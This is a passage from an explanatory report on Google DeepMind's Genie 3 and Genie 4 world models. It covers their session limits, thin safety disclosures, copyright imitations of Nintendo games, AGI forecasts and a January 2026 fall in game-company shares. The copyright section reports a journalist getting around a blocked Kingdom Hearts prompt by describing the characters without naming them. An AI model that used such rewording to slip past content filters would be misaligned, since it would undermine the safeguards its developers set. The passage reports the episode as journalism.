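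Genie 4 also works with a language model. Gangwar reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated instruction into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. This might fix the key-and-door problem, because Gemini could keep track of who has the key. But an agent would then learn partly from Gemini's script, which was also a weakness of DeepMind's robotics experiment.

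At the same time, Google added real-time events to Genie 3, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), so subscribers got a version of this feature 15 months after DeepMind announced it. Google also raised Genie 3's session limit from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

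Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Gangwar wrote that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) also said an experience can last up to two minutes. On its Genie 4 page, however, Google DeepMind puts the limit at "around a minute of continuous interaction".

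Reporters may have described Genie 4's two minutes differently because the figure could be double either of two one-minute figures for Genie 3, its visual memory and its original session length in Project Genie. A two-minute memory would be no use in a one-minute session. Most likely the model can manage two minutes at best, and DeepMind is prepared to promise only one. Either way, Genie 3 now offers longer sessions than Genie 4, which replaced it. DeepMind also warns that details in Genie 4 drift more as a session goes on, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around, so Genie 3 may suit agents with long tasks better.

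### The responsibility statements

In the 2025 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" created new safety challenges. They had worked with DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation Team and presented limited access as a way to learn about the risks. They did not name a specific hazard, describe a test, or give a threshold the model had to meet before wider release.

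The operator of an ordinary video generator can check the finished clip before anyone sees it, but Genie 3 shows each frame as it makes it, so nobody can review a session in advance. Even a harmless prompt can lead to a harmful scene, depending on what the user does next.

Google DeepMind barely changed the wording of its Genie 3 product page after Project Genie opened. Google's January launch post had a section on building responsibly, but the problems it listed were product faults, such as unrealistic physics and delayed controls. Google gave more concrete information on the help page. It prohibits users from knowingly generating harmful or illegal content, has precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people, and lets users flag offensive results.

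The Genie 4 statement is more specific. Google DeepMind cites internal safety evaluations meant to prevent "harmful or malicious content", guardrails consistent with those on its other models, and an initial release to trusted testers. It also marks all of Genie 4's video and audio with SynthID, a watermark that people cannot see or hear but software can detect. According to overfeed.news, the watermark covers everything Project Genie generates. It can help expose a generated clip passed off as real footage if somebody checks for it, but it does not stop a user from making the clip.

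DeepMind gives no results from the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how often the guardrails fail. Such results would normally go in a model card, a developer's description of a model's training, tests and known risks. Neither the Genie 3 nor the Genie 4 page mentions one.

The statements also leave out agent training, the use that DeepMind's claim about AGI is based on. The safeguards cover what people might generate and watch, but not what an agent might learn in a faulty simulated world and then do outside it.

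### Worlds that looked like Nintendo's

The first public test of the guardrails concerned copyright. Before Project Genie's launch, Peters used it to make playable imitations of Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. The tool blocked a prompt naming characters from Kingdom Hearts, a game series with Disney characters. When he described the characters without naming them, it produced a preview that clearly resembled them but then blocked the world from being generated. Google evidently checked for copyrighted material at more than one stage, but the checks had not stopped the earlier imitations.

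Peters asked why he had been able to use Nintendo's characters. Diego Rivas, a product manager at DeepMind, replied that Project Genie was an experimental prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides", and that Google was monitoring it closely and listening to feedback. Shortly before the article appeared, Project Genie began refusing to generate Super Mario 64 worlds, citing the "interests of third-party content providers".

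Other users posted worlds in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto, according to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported takedowns of clips and criticized the tool for having no guardrails against exploiting intellectual property. That overstates the problem, given the Kingdom Hearts refusals, but the guardrails were patchy.

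The imitations also raised questions about Google's training data. Rivas told Peters only that the model was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". In the Zelda world, the hero Link opened a paraglider when he jumped. This surprised Peters, who guessed that the model had learned it from the many online gameplay videos. If so, Genie 3 had learned what usually happens in Zelda footage, which is different from learning how things fall. Togelius's finding that familiar scenarios worked best is consistent with this.

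### Releasing in stages

The usual argument for a staged release is that a developer can find problems while few people are exposed to them and changing course is still easy. The Mario block is a small example. Safety was probably not the only reason for the limits. Google also wanted to learn how people would use the model, and it may have had too few computers to serve everyone, since it warns on its help page of queues and lower picture quality when the servers are busy.

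The complaint is that the developer chooses the early testers and everyone else has to wait. *WBench* appeared nine months after DeepMind announced Genie 3, and *WMEval* appeared in the same month as Genie 4, so outsiders were still measuring Genie 3 when DeepMind introduced its successor. Google had also not blocked Mario worlds after nearly six months of invited testing, and a journalist exposed the gap within days of getting access.

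Restricted testing before a public launch is easy to defend, because it could reveal gaps in the guardrails before they lead to harms more serious than a Nintendo imitation. Keeping the test results private is harder to justify, since DeepMind could have published the failure rates of its guardrails, or of Genie 3's memory, without letting anyone else use the model.

Researchers may not have to wait as long to test Genie 4. Google DeepMind also offers it through the Gemini API, a programming interface, though Gangwar reported that API access would begin with selected partners. Researchers could use the API to measure failure rates without automating a web browser.

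## How forecasters and investors reacted

No forecaster appears to have published an earlier date for AGI and given Genie 3 as the reason. Strong evidence that AGI was close would have given them a reason to do so. The model did prompt enthusiasm and at least one prediction with a deadline, and in January 2026 it set off a steep fall in the shares of several game companies.

Someone who is only enthusiastic about Genie 3 hasn't made a claim that could turn out wrong. A dated prediction could, but it doesn't show what the forecaster expected a week earlier. To find out how much Genie 3 changed someone's mind, we would need their forecasts from before and after the announcement.

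### Enthusiasm in the week of GPT-5

Tejas Kulkarni drew the boldest conclusion, even though he had watched Genie 3 fail with block towers and locked doors. He called it "the final piece before we get full AGI" and thought it was in many ways closer to artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses people). But he expected AGI only after somebody scaled up "something like this", and he gave no date, so no result in any particular year could prove him wrong.

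He was more definite about games, predicting that this technology would disrupt the industry within five years, or by August 2030. He did not define disruption, so he could claim to have been right even if studios only used world models to sketch levels. If he meant that studios would abandon their game engines, he was disagreeing with Togelius, who had tried the same preview and doubted that this would happen.

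In his newsletter of 10 August 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans called Genie 3 the week's third big story, after OpenAI's open models and its new flagship, GPT-5. Big-budget games had become very expensive because so many people build their environments by hand, and he thought it "pretty clear" that AI would automate much of that work. He did not connect Genie 3 with AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after DeepMind announced Genie 3, and GPT-5 took most of the attention. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter led with GPT-5 and gave Genie 3 one line. The presenter of AI Explained urged viewers not to overlook Genie 3 that week, but had also asked its makers whether it would lead to reliable agents.

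GPT-5 may have made Genie 3 look better by comparison. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* described the general response to the language model as "underwhelming", since it was not much better than what was already on the market. Genie 3, by contrast, did something most people had never seen a computer do. That novelty is a good reason to be impressed, but it is weak evidence about which of the two models brought AGI closer.

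### Forecasts that did move

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, modestly lengthened his AI timelines that month. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* introduces an interview about his reasons. It cites developments such as GPT-5 and the gold medals that AI systems had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and describes this progress as on trend. On-trend results can still lengthen a forecast because they make the fastest scenarios less likely.

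Mowshowitz called GPT-5 "the main happening this week" in *AI #129* (2025). In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he argued that AGI was possible within years and again pointed to GPT-5, which he considered a large improvement on GPT-4 and in line with the trend.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports revised forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

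Their main evidence was the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, in terms of how long the same tasks take skilled people. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, the time left until it reaches a required level is

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{required}}}{H_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

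where $d$ is the doubling time and $H$ is the horizon. The group's full model is more complicated, since it lets the pace of progress change, but the simple version shows why the dates moved. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of $d$ from 5.5 months to 4, so ten doublings would take 40 months where they had previously taken 55. He also lowered the required horizon from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly another six months.

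An agent that learns to find mushrooms in a generated forest does not change any of these quantities. Kokotajlo's other reasons also concerned coding or the general pace of AI: revenue from Anthropic's coding tool, how closely events were following *AI 2027*, and the continued confidence of researchers at AI companies.

The AI Futures Project expects AI that can code and do research to speed up progress in the rest of AI. If it is right, better world models and robots could come after automated research, as products of it. That is almost the reverse of DeepMind's argument that simulated worlds will help produce general agents.

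### What the forecasting questions ask

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments during 2025. The questions covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern, but not world models. The omission shows that a survey meant to track progress toward very powerful AI could leave out simulated worlds. It doesn't show that forecasters dismissed Genie 3, because the questions were written before the model existed.

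A forecast of AGI can leave out physical work. Kokotajlo explained that the AI Futures Project's forecasts define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By that definition, a household robot that was better at lifting and carrying would hardly bring AGI closer. Genie 3 might help AI outdo professional game artists, but because AGI requires mastering virtually all cognitive tasks, its arrival date depends mostly on the tasks AI masters last.

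The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first general AI system* does depend on robots. It requires the system to control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions. Its four conditions also include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person using text, images and audio.

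One system must meet all four conditions, so the date depends on whichever is met last. If that is the model car, progress in robotics should move this forecast far more than it moves Kokotajlo's. Even then, Genie 3 would matter only if robots could learn fine assembly in its worlds. SIMA 2 mostly practised navigating them, which is little help with fitting a small wheel to an axle.

In February 2025, six months before Genie 3, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. The middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A later median would not show whether Genie 3 had changed the forecast, because forecasters who returned to the question in August 2025 would also have been reacting to GPT-5.

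### A market on generated computer screens

Genie 3 could affect coding and office work more directly if developers used similar models to imitate software. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, can bet on this possibility in *When will Genie-like methods be used to train a frontier model*. The price of each answer is an estimate of its probability.

The question's author imagines an agent learning to use an insurance company's claims system. To train one now, a developer would need the company's permission to use the system or a programmed copy of it. A world model could generate a new system for each practice session, drawing each screen in response to the agent's clicks. The author recognises that text is the obvious obstacle, because a claims form is full of small words and numbers, and Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the prompt supplies it. The model would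 also have to retain what the agent typed three screens earlier.

In April 2026 the market's probability was 39 per cent by the end of 2027 and 49 per cent by the end of 2029, which leaves only ten percentage points for 2028 and 2029 together. The remaining 51 per cent covers the possibilities that it happens later, that it never happens, or that a developer does it without anyone confirming it. These figures carry little weight because only two people had traded, and one more with a strong opinion could have changed them considerably.

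Developers may not need the method, either. Epoch AI reported that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 per cent when the survey's participants made their forecasts to 72.6 per cent at the end of 2025, above their median forecast of 60 per cent. AI systems were already improving at computer use faster than forecast, so developers have less reason to replace working software with an unreliable imitation.

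### The fall in game-company shares

Shares in video game companies fell sharply the day after Project Genie opened to American subscribers. Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported afternoon losses of 10 per cent for Take-Two, which publishes Grand Theft Auto, over 12 per cent for the gaming platform Roblox, and 21 per cent for Unity, which makes a widely used game engine. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* reported that Unity's shares had closed at $38.40 the day before and fell as low as $27.80, a drop of about 28 per cent, although the article gives it as 35 per cent.

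The table compares the closing prices in The Verge's *Video game company stock prices dip* with the October prices in Moadel's *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (2026). The 29 January prices for Roblox and Take-Two are calculated from The Verge's percentages.

| Company | Close, 29 January 2026 | Close, 30 January | Morning of 7 October | Change since 29 January |
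|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | $38.40 | $29.10 (−24%) | $46.57 | +21% |
| Roblox | about $75.70 | $65.76 (−13%) | $43.87 | −42% |
| Take-Two | about $239.30 | $220.30 (−8%) | $201.90 | −16% |

Investors seem to have feared cheaper competition. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) described a belief that world models would make immersive worlds much cheaper to build and flood the market with new games, some copying famous ones.

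Unity's share price reflects the profits investors expect from the company, so trades on 30 January don't necessarily show what investors believed about AGI. Someone who thought AGI was impossible could still have sold Unity shares because they expected fewer studios to pay for its engine, while a buyer might have expected AGI within five years but judged that one-minute worlds were no threat to the company.

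The timing also suggests that AGI had little to do with the fall. DeepMind had announced Genie 3 and made its claim about AGI almost six months earlier. The news in January was that paying customers could use a limited version of the model. This added little evidence about AGI, but it showed that Google was willing to turn the research into a product.

Many people who knew the industry thought investors had overreacted. Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at mBank, called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator", Sherwood News reported. Andrew Marok of Raymond James argued that commercial games need deterministic play, in which the same action reliably has the same result. Andrew Green, the chief executive of Storygrounds, told PocketGamer.biz that the reaction showed "how little Wall Street understands games". Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, described world models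 as complementary to game engines, though he had an obvious interest in persuading investors of that.

By October, Unity's shares had more than recovered. They rose 4 per cent on the morning of 7 October, when the company announced a partnership with Google, but they were already well above their January price. The recovery does not prove that investors had regained confidence in game engines. Moadel noted that revenue from Unity's game-making tools had grown by only 2 per cent in a year, while advertising revenue in its other main division had grown by 35 per cent. Roblox and Take-Two had fallen further, but Project Genie can't explain the whole decline because eight months of other news had also affected their prices.

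The partnership is more directly relevant to Kulkarni's prediction about games. Google's experimental Playground already lets adults make games by describing them. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Google Playground and Unity Spark will enable creators to easily generate 3D games* that Google and Unity were building a new platform together for release later in the year. The platform's more capable tool, Unity Spark, will run on Unity's engine. Google evidently still saw a use for a conventional engine, even with Genie 4 only weeks from release.

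Zhang Junbo, who runs Unity's Chinese business, expects this division of labour to last. He told Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that he doubted a one-sentence prompt could produce a complete game, which also needs rules, balanced numbers and years of maintenance. He expected AI to transform game production, which has relied on dozens of specialist trades, with the engine coordinating the models, artwork, code and publishing. That could still count as the disruption Kulkarni predicted, but it would leave engine makers in business.
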